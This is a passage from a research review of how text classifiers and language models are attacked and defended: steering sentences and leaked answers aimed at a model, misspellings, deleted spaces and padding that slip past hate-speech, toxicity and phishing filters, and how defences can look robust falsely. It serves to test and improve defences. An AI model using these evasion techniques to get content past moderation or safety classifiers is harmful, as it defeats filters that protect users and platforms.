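| All of these, plus leaked answers | −30.0 | −3.0 | −7.4 |

Training on one set of steering sentences strongly protected the model against others with different wording. Training on padding halved the success of steering sentences, even though the padding contained no instructions. Perhaps the model learned to give less weight to any sentence that was out of place.

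Character edits were much harder to defend against. Even training on character edits reduced the success of unseen ones by only 3.7 points, so a defence did not necessarily transfer well to other attacks in the same broad category. The same training made unseen padding more successful by 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.4). That increase is unlikely to be due to the choice of test texts, but it could be due to chance in training, because the researchers trained each of these copies only once.

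Research on images had already found that protection against one kind of change can increase vulnerability to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model. In their experiments, image classifiers trained on several attacks at once were less robust than those trained on each attack separately. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training image classifiers against elastic distortions sometimes made them more vulnerable to other changes. The proof does not cover text, and the combined training of reward models shows that a broader defence need not be weaker.

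Khan and P found the same uneven protection in two other kinds of defence. They wrote a program to clean up texts, based on only some of their attacks, and finalised its code before testing it on the rest. On one version of Laya, the program made the steering sentences and leaked answers it was built for 72% less successful, but unseen steering sentences only 27% less successful. They also built a detector that removes the names of the possible answers from a text and measures how much the model's probabilities change. They scored how well it told successful attacks from unaltered texts, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.95 for unseen attacks that added or disguised text aimed at a chosen answer, but 0.46 for character edits and padding.

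These figures are averages over fixed attacks, but robust accuracy depends on the worst change available. On the copy of Laya trained on all four kinds of attack, a typical unseen attack string succeeded about 5% of the time. When Khan and P took the best of 34 strings for each text, the success rate was 58%. A real attacker would need enough attempts to find the string that works, but a defence that stops 95% of individual attempts may still fail on most texts. The study used only synthetic texts labelled by a language model, so the exact rates may not hold for real messages.

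Developers can train classifiers on more kinds of attack. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) trained Bangla sentiment classifiers on paraphrases, texts translated into English and back, and several kinds of word substitution. Training on all of these together made every attack tested succeed less often. But the attacks tested were the same ones used in training, and none of them inserted a space or added a line of harmless words.

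## Do defences built for misspellings and padding hold?

If defences against synonyms miss misspellings and padding, an operator could defend against those instead. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) tested this on seven hate-speech classifiers. Retraining repaired most of the damage from misspellings and padding. But when an attacker used the very simple method of deleting every space, retraining did almost nothing for the five classifiers that take whole words as input.

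### Seven classifiers and six attacks

The researchers rebuilt seven classifiers from four earlier papers. Five split each text into words. The other two counted runs of one to five characters, so "plan" contributed "p", "pl", "pla" and so on. Of the six attacks, two altered letters, by swapping them inside words or replacing them with similar-looking numbers. Two altered spacing, by splitting words or removing every space. The last two appended 10 to 50 words, either from a list of common English words or from the harmless training texts. None of the attacks searched for the best change or used the classifiers' confidence scores.

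For each attack, Gröndahl and colleagues added an attacked copy of every training text, hateful or not, retrained the classifier, and tested it on the same attack. The table gives F1 scores on hateful texts for two of the classifiers. The word-based one is an LSTM, a neural network that reads one word at a time.

| Attack | Word-based, attacked | Word-based, retrained | Character-based, attacked | Character-based, retrained |
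|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | – | 0.75 | – |
| Swapped letters | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Numbers for letters | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Split words | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| All spaces removed | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Common words added | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Harmless training words added | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

A word-based classifier splits a text at its spaces, so it treats a comment without spaces as one long word that is not in its vocabulary. Every such comment becomes the same unknown token, so the classifier gives them all the same answer, which here was "not hateful". Retraining on such comments adds each one to the vocabulary as a new word, which helps only if somebody later posts exactly the same comment.

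Padding consists of ordinary words already in the vocabulary. In the retraining data, these words appear at the end of both hateful and harmless texts, so after retraining they no longer make a text look harmless. The recovery from 0.27 to 0.68 might have been smaller with other padding words, because the test and training padding came from the same list.

For a character-based classifier, deleting a space removes only the runs of characters that contained it. "Foolish plan" and "foolishplan" share "fool", "plan" and most of their other runs. An operator can also delete the spaces from every text, in training and in use. Texts that differ only in spacing then become identical, so changing the spacing no longer helps an attacker. This step lowered the F1 of the two character-based classifiers by at most 0.03.

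Gröndahl and colleagues then both removed all the spaces and added the word "love". The scores of all five word-based classifiers fell to 0.01 or below, while those of the character-based ones fell only from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

The researchers conclude that switching from words to characters is the most effective protection. Tokenization adequately explains the result for missing spaces, but the rest of the comparison is less fair. They tested both character-based classifiers on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, and all the word-based ones on tweets, which averaged about 20, so adding fifty words would dilute a typical tweet more than a typical comment.

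Commercial filters also had trouble with missing spaces. In *All You Need is "Leet"*, Kahu and Ahuja (2025) removed the spaces from tweets, which moved about 80% of them out of the "toxic" category on the toxicity-scoring service Perspective. Swapping letters in the two most toxic words moved only 31%. The tests appear to date from about 2019, so the results may not apply to later versions of Perspective. Kahu and Ahuja suggest using a dictionary to put the spaces back, but warn that a string can often be split in more than one way.

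Padding exploits a different weakness. A comment is hateful if any part of it is hateful, but Gröndahl and colleagues point out that classifiers weigh up the whole text. They recommend methods that look only for signs of hate. In the toy filter, this would mean allowing no negative weights, so padding could not lower the score. The filter could also no longer use evidence that a message is harmless, which would probably cause more false alarms.

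### Making different spellings identical

Deleting spaces works as a defence because texts that differ only in their spacing become identical. Two defences against typos apply the same idea to letters.

The first defence is the word recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues placed in front of BERT. Its neural network predicts each intended word from a vocabulary of 10,000, using the surrounding words and a description of the typed word that ignores the order of its inner letters. If the network predicts "unknown", a fallback rule decides which word BERT receives.

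"Foolish" and "fooilsh" have the same description, so swapping inner letters has no effect. With the best fallback rule, BERT's accuracy was 88.3% both without an attack and under the worst possible swap. Inserting a letter changes the description, and the worst insertion cut accuracy to 78.0%.

Pruthi and colleagues compared three fallback rules: passing the typed word on unchanged, consulting a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or substituting the neutral word "a". They measured how many words each version of the recogniser got wrong and its "sensitivity", the number of distinct outputs an attacker could produce by misspelling one word in different ways.

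| Fallback | Words wrong | Distinct outputs per 100 misspellings | BERT's accuracy, no attack | Worst single edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the word on | 10.2% | 30.3 | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7 | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Substitute "a" | 10.6% | 11.3 | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The second recogniser corrected the most words, but substituting "a" gave slightly better protection. An attacker can try many misspellings and keep the most damaging one, so a defence works better when it reduces them to a few distinct results, even if some of its corrections are wrong. By comparison, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under the worst single edit only from 45.8% to 47.0%.

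*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) groups together words that typos could confuse, instead of trying to guess the intended word. The paper allows an attacker one typo in every word, which gives "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible versions.

The defence builds its groups from 100,000 common words by linking any two that could turn into the same typo. For example, "fool" and "feel" can both become "feol". The safest grouping puts all linked words together, including those linked through a chain of other words. No permitted typo can then move a word from one group to another, but the classifier can no longer tell "fool" from "feel", which is a problem for a filter that looks for insults.

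Their preferred version therefore balances two aims. It starts with each word in its own group and keeps merging groups for as long as this improves the score

Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab

*Stab*, for stability, is higher when a word's typos fall into fewer groups. *Fid*, for fidelity, is higher when common words stay in separate groups. The constant γ balances the two, and Jones and colleagues chose 0.3.

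The most frequent word in each group then stands for the whole group. The program replaces every known word in each incoming text with the word that stands for its group. It treats a typo as the most frequent word that could have produced it, and replaces anything else with a placeholder. BERT trains on texts rewritten this way and never receives the original spelling.

This design makes robustness easy to measure. A typical sentence has an astronomical number of misspelled versions but only a few rewritten ones, and for 66% of the film-review sentences there is just one. Jones and colleagues could therefore test nearly all the possibilities and count the rare sentences with too many as failures. The table gives average accuracy over six language tasks:

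| System | No attack | Under a search for harmful typos | Worst permitted typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | – |
| BERT with the word recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The 71.3% is a guarantee for these test texts, so no better search for permitted typos could lower it. However, the defence reduced accuracy on ordinary text by about ten percentage points. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%.

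### Lifting the restrictions one at a time

Both defences rely on a word's first and last letters, and neither experiment let the attacker touch them. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, built an attack called Charmer and used it to find out how much this mattered. They identified five restrictions in the earlier tests:

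- The attacker may not change the same word twice.
- The first character of a word must stay the same.
- The last character must stay the same.
- Words of fewer than four characters are off limits.
- The attacker may use only lowercase English letters.

They ran Charmer on one-sentence film reviews, with a limit of ten edits per review. Without the restrictions, it succeeded 100% of the time against both defences. They then lifted one restriction at a time and kept the other four:

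| Restriction lifted | Success against the word recogniser | Success against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 0.96% |
| Changing a word only once | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Minimum word length | 74.6% | 0.96% |
| Fixed last character | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Fixed first character | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Lowercase letters only | 99.2% | 98.1% |

The way robust encodings work explains most of the second column. Changing the first letter of "foolish" gives "voolish", which is not a permitted typo of "foolish", so the program will probably replace it with the placeholder and remove the insult. Lifting the last restriction lets the attacker insert spaces, digits and punctuation. The attacker can then split the word into "foo lish", and because "lish" is one letter away from "lush", the classifier might receive "foo lush".

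The minimum word length made no difference to robust encodings, probably because Jones and colleagues had never relied on it. Their own attacker could change even short words, such as "the" to "thae".

Abad Rocamora and colleagues say these defences give a false sense of robustness, which is fair for anyone who took them as general protection against typos. The guarantee from Jones and colleagues held within its own limits, where Charmer almost always failed, but Charmer beat the word recogniser 70% of the time even with all five restrictions in place. Without the restrictions, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool BERT with the recogniser and 1.47 without it, so the recogniser made the attack slightly easier.

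Charmer makes simple edits but uses a complicated search to find them. In each round, it tests every position in the text, including the gaps between characters, by putting a space there and measuring how the classifier's scores change. It picks the 20 most promising positions, tries every available character at each one, and keeps the most damaging version. If that version does not flip the label, it starts another round.

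An average film-review sentence in this dataset has about 214 positions. If the attacker has 60 characters to choose from, the 20 selected positions require about 1,220 more queries, for a total of over 1,400 per edit. ROCKET, which picks misspellings at random without using scores, needed an average of 19 queries per abusive tweet.

Charmer's 100% success rate therefore shows that a few keystrokes can change the classifier's verdict on every review it got right, but not how often random typing would do so. Some of the successes may be invalid, because changing one letter can turn "not" into "now" and reverse a review's meaning. Still, no real attacker would follow the five restrictions, and splitting a word or changing its first letter takes no skill.

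### Where these defences help

Cleaning up text can work well against an attacker who doesn't adapt to it. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, added two steps to a phishing filter. One corrects spelling, changing up to two characters per word, and the other splits run-together words such as "travelagency".

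The researchers tested five kinds of classifier against several character-level attacks, then cleaned the emails that got through and classified them again. They did this for classifiers with only basic cleaning, such as removing numbers and special characters, and for classifiers trained with the two extra steps. The table shows the share of these emails that each system caught the second time. The first attack is the researchers' own and uses look-alike characters, insertions, deletions and substitutions. The second is a version of TextBugger limited to character changes.

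| Classifier | Own attack, basic cleaning | Own attack, full cleaning | TextBugger, basic cleaning | TextBugger, full cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.5% | 93.6% | 35.9% | 55.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 14.8% | 44.2% | 16.8% | 39.1% |
| Random forest | 18.2% | 88.5% | 32.6% | 77.9% |
| Neural network | 22.1% | 89.0% | 41.5% | 63.0% |
| Support vector machine | 18.7% | 86.9% | 35.9% | 67.8% |

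The gains are large, but Kulal and colleagues did not design their attacks to get past the spelling corrector. They altered each email until it fooled the classifier alone, and only then ran the corrector. Someone attacking the whole system could keep only the misspellings that the corrector misses. They could start with human respellings, which Le and colleagues found often survive spelling correction.

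A similar difference explains why researchers disagree about character-based models. Gröndahl and colleagues found them harder to fool than word-based models, while Pruthi and colleagues found them easier. In Pruthi and colleagues' tests, the worst single edit cut a character-based classifier's accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6%, but a word-based one's only from 79.2% to 58.6%. The two teams used different kinds of network, but they also used different attackers. Gröndahl and colleagues made changes without consulting the classifier, and a random change leaves most character runs intact. Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit, and a character-based model gives such an attacker many more distinct inputs to try. Reading characters therefore probably helps against attackers who can't test their misspellings first, but it may make the classifier easier to fool for those who can test hundreds.

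Training has also worked better than the early results suggested. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT against single edits that Charmer generated during training, without the five restrictions. This cut the success rate of a one-edit Charmer attack from 64.0% to 20.3%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. The classifier therefore got about 69% of all reviews right under attack, up from 33%. The training did not help against TextFooler's synonym substitutions, which succeeded about 95% of the time before and after.

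Training a classifier on a mix of attacks should protect it against more kinds of attack, as it did in Salman and colleagues' experiment on spam messages. But those attacks were fixed in advance, while Charmer searched for weak points in the specific classifier it was attacking. Neither experiment tested whether a classifier trained on varied attacks can withstand an attacker who then searches for its remaining weak points.

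### How many edits can a proof cover?

A proof would show that a defence holds against whatever changes the proof covers. Jia and colleagues' proof covers synonyms but not inserted spaces or padding, which newer proofs based on edit distance can cover.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, introduced a method called LipsLev that counts edits in characters. It starts from the margin *g*, the gap between the score for the correct label and the score for its closest rival. It then calculates *G*, an upper limit on how much a single edit can change that margin. The answer cannot change within

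k = ⌊ g / G ⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the margin is 2.4 and one edit can change it by at most 1, the text is safe from any two edits. In the toy filter, "What a foolish plan" scores 2, but one typo can remove the 3 points for "foolish". Dividing 2 by 3 and rounding down gives zero, which is correct, since one typo is enough to get past that filter.

LipsLev calculates the most that each layer of a neural network can magnify a difference in its input, and multiplies these limits to get *G*. Training keeps *G* at 1 or below, so the classifier can't get a larger margin just by becoming more sensitive to each character. Checking a text takes a single run of the classifier, which makes the method about 10,000 times as fast as earlier ones. But it applies only to a fairly simple kind of network, and its guarantees cover only a few edits. When the task was to sort news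 stories by topic, it certified 38.80% of the stories against one edit and 13.93% against two.

ROCKET's altered tweets averaged 1,083 character edits from the originals, and still about three edits without the padding. In Kahu and Ahuja's test, removing the spaces from a tweet took about ten edits. A certificate for one edit covers a single split word, such as "foo lish", only if the attacker changes nothing else.

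Other certificates count tokens, so adding "peace" once is likely to cost one edit instead of six. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, use a form of randomised smoothing in which each copy of a text loses some of its tokens at random. Suppose each token disappears with probability *p* and an attacker adds *r* tokens. All the added tokens disappear from a given copy with probability *p<sup>r</sup>*, and what remains is a copy that the original text could have produced. If the correct label wins a share *q* of the votes on the original text, its share on the padded text must therefore be at least

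p<sup>r</sup> × q

The proof works if this is more than half. When *p* is 0.9, the proof can cover at most six added tokens, even if the original vote was unanimous.

The same formula shows why the defence cannot handle ROCKET's padding in practice. To cover 180 added tokens, *p* would have to be above 0.996. At that rate, about 95% of the copies of a 14-word tweet would contain none of its words, leaving the classifier nothing to classify.

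Huang and colleagues improve on earlier versions by letting *p* depend on the length of the text, because long texts can lose more tokens and still make sense. They report that this increases the median number of altered texts covered by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 100-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, that amounts to roughly five more edits, because there are about three million ways to replace one token in the text.

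Edit distance is also a poor measure of padding. It counts 180 added copies of a harmless word as a large change, although a reader can easily ignore them. The toy filter without negative weights is safe from any amount of padding, but one typo is still enough to evade it.

### What happens to ordinary messages

A filter handles far more ordinary messages than attacks, so even a small loss of accuracy on unaltered text can outweigh a defence's benefit against attacks. This loss is most likely where the text contains unusual but correct words.

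Replacing unknown words with "a" was the best fallback for film reviews, but it was a bad choice for text full of names in tests by Pruthi and colleagues. On a task of recognising paraphrases, the version of their recogniser that used this fallback cut BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% before any attack, because it altered names that were spelled correctly. Passing unknown words on unchanged avoided the loss and gave slightly better accuracy under the worst single edit, at 84.5% compared with 82.5%, although the test used only 200 examples.

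Spelling correction had mixed effects on Kulal and colleagues' phishing filters. The classifier that was most accurate with basic cleaning, a neural network, caught 90.1% of unaltered phishing emails with that cleaning and 93.1% with full cleaning. But its precision, the share of flagged emails that were phishing, fell from 83.4% to 77.2%. Based on these figures, false alarms rose from about 800 to about 1,240 among 22,458 legitimate emails. Some of the other classifiers became more precise but missed more phishing, so an operator would have to measure the effect on each filter separately.

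None of these experiments measured false alarms on dialect or slang, but the way the defences work suggests there would be some. A program that treats unfamiliar words as misspellings of familiar ones could change the Scots word "bairn", meaning a child, to "barn". That would usually be harmless, but if robust encodings put "fowl" in the same group as "fool", an abuse filter could mistake a recipe for an insult. People whose everyday vocabulary differs from the training data would encounter such errors more often, and an average accuracy score could easily hide this difference.

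## When does a weak attack show that a defence never worked?

The toy filter that catches every synonym of "foolish" works perfectly within its limits, but it misses misspellings because nobody designed it to handle them. Other defences fail in a more basic way, because they leave in place the errors they were supposed to remove and only make them harder for one kind of search to find. In both cases an elaborate attack fails and a crude one succeeds, so the two failures look alike from outside.

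### Keeping the attack within the declared limits

A weak attack shows that a defence never worked if the attack still succeeds when restricted to the perturbations that the designers said the defence would resist.

Suppose the designers of a filter claim 80% robust accuracy against anyone who misspells up to two words. A crude attack that uses both typos and padding cuts accuracy to 30%. A tester then reruns the attack without padding and with at most two misspelt words. If accuracy recovers to 80% or more, the original attack succeeded by going outside the threat model, and the claim has not yet been disproved. If accuracy stays below 80%, the claim is false.

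Even a weak attack can show that a defence never worked, because robust accuracy measures the worst case over a set of allowed changes to the text. It can't be higher than the accuracy under any attack that stays inside that set, however crude. An error caused by an allowed change counts against the defence no matter how the attacker found it, even if more sophisticated attacks failed.

If the confined attack fails, that doesn't show the defence works, because it may still contain errors that a better search would find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry, because an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way through, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A defence can also have both faults at once.

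The verdict also depends on how the undefended classifier scores under the same confined attack. If it also scores 30%, the defence has achieved nothing. If it scores 10%, the defence has helped, but much less than its designers claimed.

### How a score can hide an error

Gradient masking takes its name from attacks that follow gradients, but it can also mislead attacks that only read confidence scores. Suppose a filter computes a margin *m*, the raw score for "abusive" minus the raw score for "harmless", and blocks a message when the margin is positive. It converts the margin into a confidence that the message is abusive:

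confidence = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−m/T</sup>)

The constant *T* is called the temperature and is normally 1. Lowering it to 0.02 multiplies every margin by 50 before the conversion. The table shows the effect on "Only a foolish clown would buy this ugly toaster", with invented margins:

| Words misspelt | Margin | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 0.02 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 98.2% | 100% | Blocked |
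| foolish | 1.5 | 81.8% | 100% | Blocked |
| clown | 2.0 | 88.1% | 100% | Blocked |
| toaster | 3.9 | 98.0% | 100% | Blocked |
| foolish and clown | −0.5 | 37.8% | 0% | Passes |

At the normal temperature, an attack that reads the scores can identify "foolish" and "clown" as the most important words. It misspells both and evades the classifier. At the low temperature, no single change appears to move the score, because the true values are so close to 1 that a computer rounds them all to exactly 1. The attack may then waste its two edits on "toaster" and "buy".

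The two filters still block the same messages, because dividing a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. An attacker who ignores the scores and misspells two of these three words at random has a one-in-three chance of getting past either filter.

### Warning signs in image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which a defence can spoil gradients. It may contain a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. It may behave randomly, so that a gradient measured once is unreliable. Or it may involve such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. They list five symptoms:

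| Symptom | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat attacks that take many steps | More steps should help unless the search is getting stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| Random search finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss | Gradients should lead to errors faster than luck |
| Attacks with no limit on changes succeed less than 100% of the time | With no limit, an attacker can replace the input entirely |
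| Looser limits don't increase success | The larger set still contains every error in the smaller one |

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were meant to protect image classifiers against attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the researchers circumvented six completely and one partially. The other two, which used adversarial training, kept accuracies of 47% and 15% under attack.

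Athalye and colleagues kept their attacks within the limits stated in each paper. For most of the defences, this meant changing each pixel's brightness by at most about 3% of the full range. They note that exceeding those limits would often have fooled the classifiers easily, but would not have disproved the original claims.

A later experiment, also on images, is an unusually clear case. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end, very briefly. The table gives accuracy on small photographs, with the same limit on pixel changes throughout:

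| Attack | Ordinary classifier | With front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| Standard gradient-based attack | 0% | 88% |
| Random search guided by scores | 1% | 1% |
| Gradient-based attack that bypasses the front end | – | 0% |

The random search fooled the classifier almost every time even with the front end in place, although it had less information than the gradient-based attack. Both attacks had to obey the same limit, so the front end had removed essentially none of the errors, even though it had seemed to make a defenceless classifier almost impossible to fool.

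Random search doesn't always expose the problem. Boytsov and colleagues also built three classifiers with front ends and set the system to pick one at random for each query. Random search left accuracy at 74%, but an attack that bypassed the front ends cut it to 3%. Because the scores changed from one query to the next, they didn't show whether a change to the image had helped.

These symptoms need some care when applied to text, because text attacks often search different sets of changes. Morris and colleagues' small classifier had no defence that could mask anything, yet DeepWordBug did far more damage to it than the gradient-guided HotFlip, which looks like the second symptom. A comparison between attacks is evidence about masking only if the attacks could have produced the same altered texts.

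### Overconfident text classifiers

Most text attacks use the classifier's scores, so saturated scores are the more likely problem. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, which they had trained to label short film reviews positive or negative. Lowering its temperature after training raised its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98% without changing any of its answers, yet it appeared to triple the classifier's accuracy under three of four attacks.

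| Classifier | No attack | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Overconfident on purpose | 89.0% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| The same, attacker rescales scores | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Overconfident by accident | 87.9% | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| The same, attacker rescales scores | 87.9% | 31.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

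An attacker can undo the effect by collecting some labelled texts and finding the temperature at which the classifier's confidence best matches how often it is right. The attacker then divides the raw scores by this temperature and uses the results to guide the search. The altered texts are still tested on the original classifier, so the rescaling only helps find errors that the classifier already makes. As the table shows, rescaling brought accuracy back almost to the level of the ordinary classifier.

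The last two rows are more worrying for readers of papers about new defences. They come from an adversarial training method that Raina and colleagues adapted from work on images. They traced the overconfidence to one step in that method, gradient normalisation, which makes every training update the same length. Adding this step to ordinary training, without any attacked texts, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 47.2%, but rescaling brought it back down to 18.8%. A team could easily include such a step for unrelated reasons and report a robust classifier in good faith.

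Raina and colleagues also checked how the attacks had gone wrong. TextFooler and PWWS both begin by ranking the words in a text by importance. The researchers compared each attack's rankings for the ordinary classifier and its overconfident copy, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The averages were only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, although the underlying classifier was identical and so the most important words were too. With only two labels, a change of temperature shouldn't alter TextFooler's ranking at all if the computer kept every decimal place. Rounding is therefore a likely cause, since it leaves the attack with a list of tied words.

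The size of the illusion varied with the task. Under TextFooler, extreme confidence raised accuracy from 31.6% to 84.8% on news stories sorted by topic, but only from 5.8% to 16.6% on tweets sorted by emotion. On the film reviews, BERT and RoBERTa gave similar results to DeBERTa.

Raising the temperature during training can also produce a real improvement. Training at a temperature of 200 forces the classifier to separate the raw scores for the two labels more widely. Even after rescaling, this increased accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, though these gains are much smaller than the ones that disappeared. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point.

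### Attacks that don't need the scores

A decision-only attack such as ROCKET uses only whether a text passes. Raina and colleagues deliberately made a classifier overconfident, but it gives every text the same label as the ordinary one, so ROCKET would work equally well against both. An operator who hides the scores, or rounds them to whole percentages, would defeat the rescaling trick but would not slow ROCKET down.

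An attack run without access to a classifier's scores can make the classifier look more robust than it is. When Chen and colleagues ran TextFooler without scores against an undefended BERT, its success rate on abusive tweets was 10.4%, which might have suggested that the classifier was fairly robust. But SememePSO's success rate was 66.9%, which showed that word substitutions could still cause many errors.

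Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that decision-only attacks, though simple, can match gradient-based attacks if they run for long enough. In one case, they tested a complicated image classifier that made random choices while computing its answer, and found that random changes to the image worked surprisingly well. They eventually noticed that the classifier misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time when they submitted the same image repeatedly. An attacker could therefore succeed by sending one unaltered image over and over until the classifier made a mistake.

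A text filter that made random choices could have the same weakness. Someone whose comment it blocked could simply press "post" again.

### Replaying old attacks

Searching for errors in a defended classifier can be slow, so researchers often attack an undefended classifier and give the resulting texts to the defended one. This measures whether the defence handles texts that fooled a different classifier, without searching for the defended classifier's own errors.

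Raina and colleagues measured the difference on the classifier that had become overconfident by accident. The table shows its accuracy under three kinds of test:

| Test | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack, misled by the scores | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Texts replayed from an ordinary classifier | 48.9% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| Direct attack with rescaled scores | 31.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

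Replaying avoids the misleading scores, so for three of the attacks it lowered accuracy more than the naive direct attack did. But it still left accuracy near 50%, when the true figure was at most 18.4%. This fits a rule of thumb from Tramèr and colleagues that even the best replayed attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, so they generally cannot disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

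The exception is when an attack is replayed between two nearly identical classifiers. Boytsov and colleagues' front ends hardly changed the images, so attacks made on the classifier alone also worked very well on the defended system. Their most extreme example combined front ends, random selection and some adversarial training. AutoAttack, a popular package of automated attacks, left this system with 90.8% accuracy. Replaying images made to fool the classifier without its front end cut accuracy to 18.2%. Replaying takes little enough effort to be worth including in any test, but surviving it is very weak evidence that a defence works.

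### Searches that stop too soon

A direct attack can also fail because the tester gives it too little time. Tramèr and colleagues studied an image defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting how the network behaves a short distance away. The designers intended this effect, and they reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined the defence with adversarial training.

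The designers had tested the defence with gradient-based attacks of 20 to 40 steps, but had not repeated the attacks from different starting points. According to Tramèr and colleagues, repetition alone often lowers accuracy by ten points or more. The designers had also tested the defence on images made to fool a separately trained copy of the network, and considered this the strongest black-box attack available.

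Tramèr and colleagues first tried a 400-step search, but it jumped about and seemed to find errors only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps with the averaged gradient, accuracy fell to 0.16%. The defence had done harm, because combining it with adversarial training gave a worse result than adversarial training alone.

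Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defences, most of them for images, and stayed within the limits the designers had set. Nearly all the designers had tried attacks tailored to their own defence, but many had reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence without adapting it properly. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. According to Carlini, Rando and colleagues in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), researchers have shown more than thirty published defences against adversarial examples to be ineffective, and a search without gradients is often enough to break one.

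For text, a small attack budget made the retriever that Tamber and colleagues trained against simple edits look more robust than it was, although their larger budget also allowed more edits. Researchers can seldom measure exactly how many errors a search has missed, because they would need to know the true robust accuracy. The robust encodings of Jones and colleagues are an exception, because a program can check nearly every version of a sentence. Their search, which tried only a handful of typos per word, missed errors on about 2% of texts. It would probably miss more against a defence that leaves the attacker more distinct versions to search.

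### FGWS and the typo correctors

ROCKET beat FGWS with changes outside the defence's threat model. Mozes and colleagues restricted their claims to word-level attacks, and all six of ROCKET's rules either alter characters or add words. If a tester allowed only whole-word swaps, none of ROCKET's rules could be used.

Mozes and colleagues tested the nearest equivalent within the limits, an attack that swaps random words for random synonyms. It lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on long film reviews to 87.3%, and FGWS's replacements raised it to 91.0%, so this weak attack did not defeat the defence.

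That doesn't show that FGWS is robust to word substitution. BERT-Attack also swaps whole words, and FGWS flagged only about a third of its abusive tweets. Mozes and colleagues had also relied on replayed texts, because they ran their attacks against the classifier alone and only then applied FGWS. The attacks never had to evade FGWS, so this isn't gradient masking, in which the defence obstructs the attack's search.

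FGWS detects attacks by the rare words they tend to use, so an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid such words. Tramèr and colleagues took a similar approach against an image detector that relied on altered images reacting unusually to random noise. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal of their attack so that each altered image produced almost the same scores as some ordinary image from another category, and kept those scores stable under noise. The detector then caught none of them. For FGWS, though, Mozes and colleagues found that avoiding rare words makes the attacks themselves much weaker.

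The evidence is stronger for the word recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues put in front of BERT. They claimed protection against one or two edits inside words. For single edits, they tried every permitted change until one fooled the classifier, so the result doesn't depend on a search that the defence could have disrupted. The improvement in accuracy from 45.8% to 75% is therefore real for single edits of the permitted kinds. The 68% accuracy for two edits is less certain, because they fixed the most damaging first edit before looking for a second and may have missed pairs that work only in combination.

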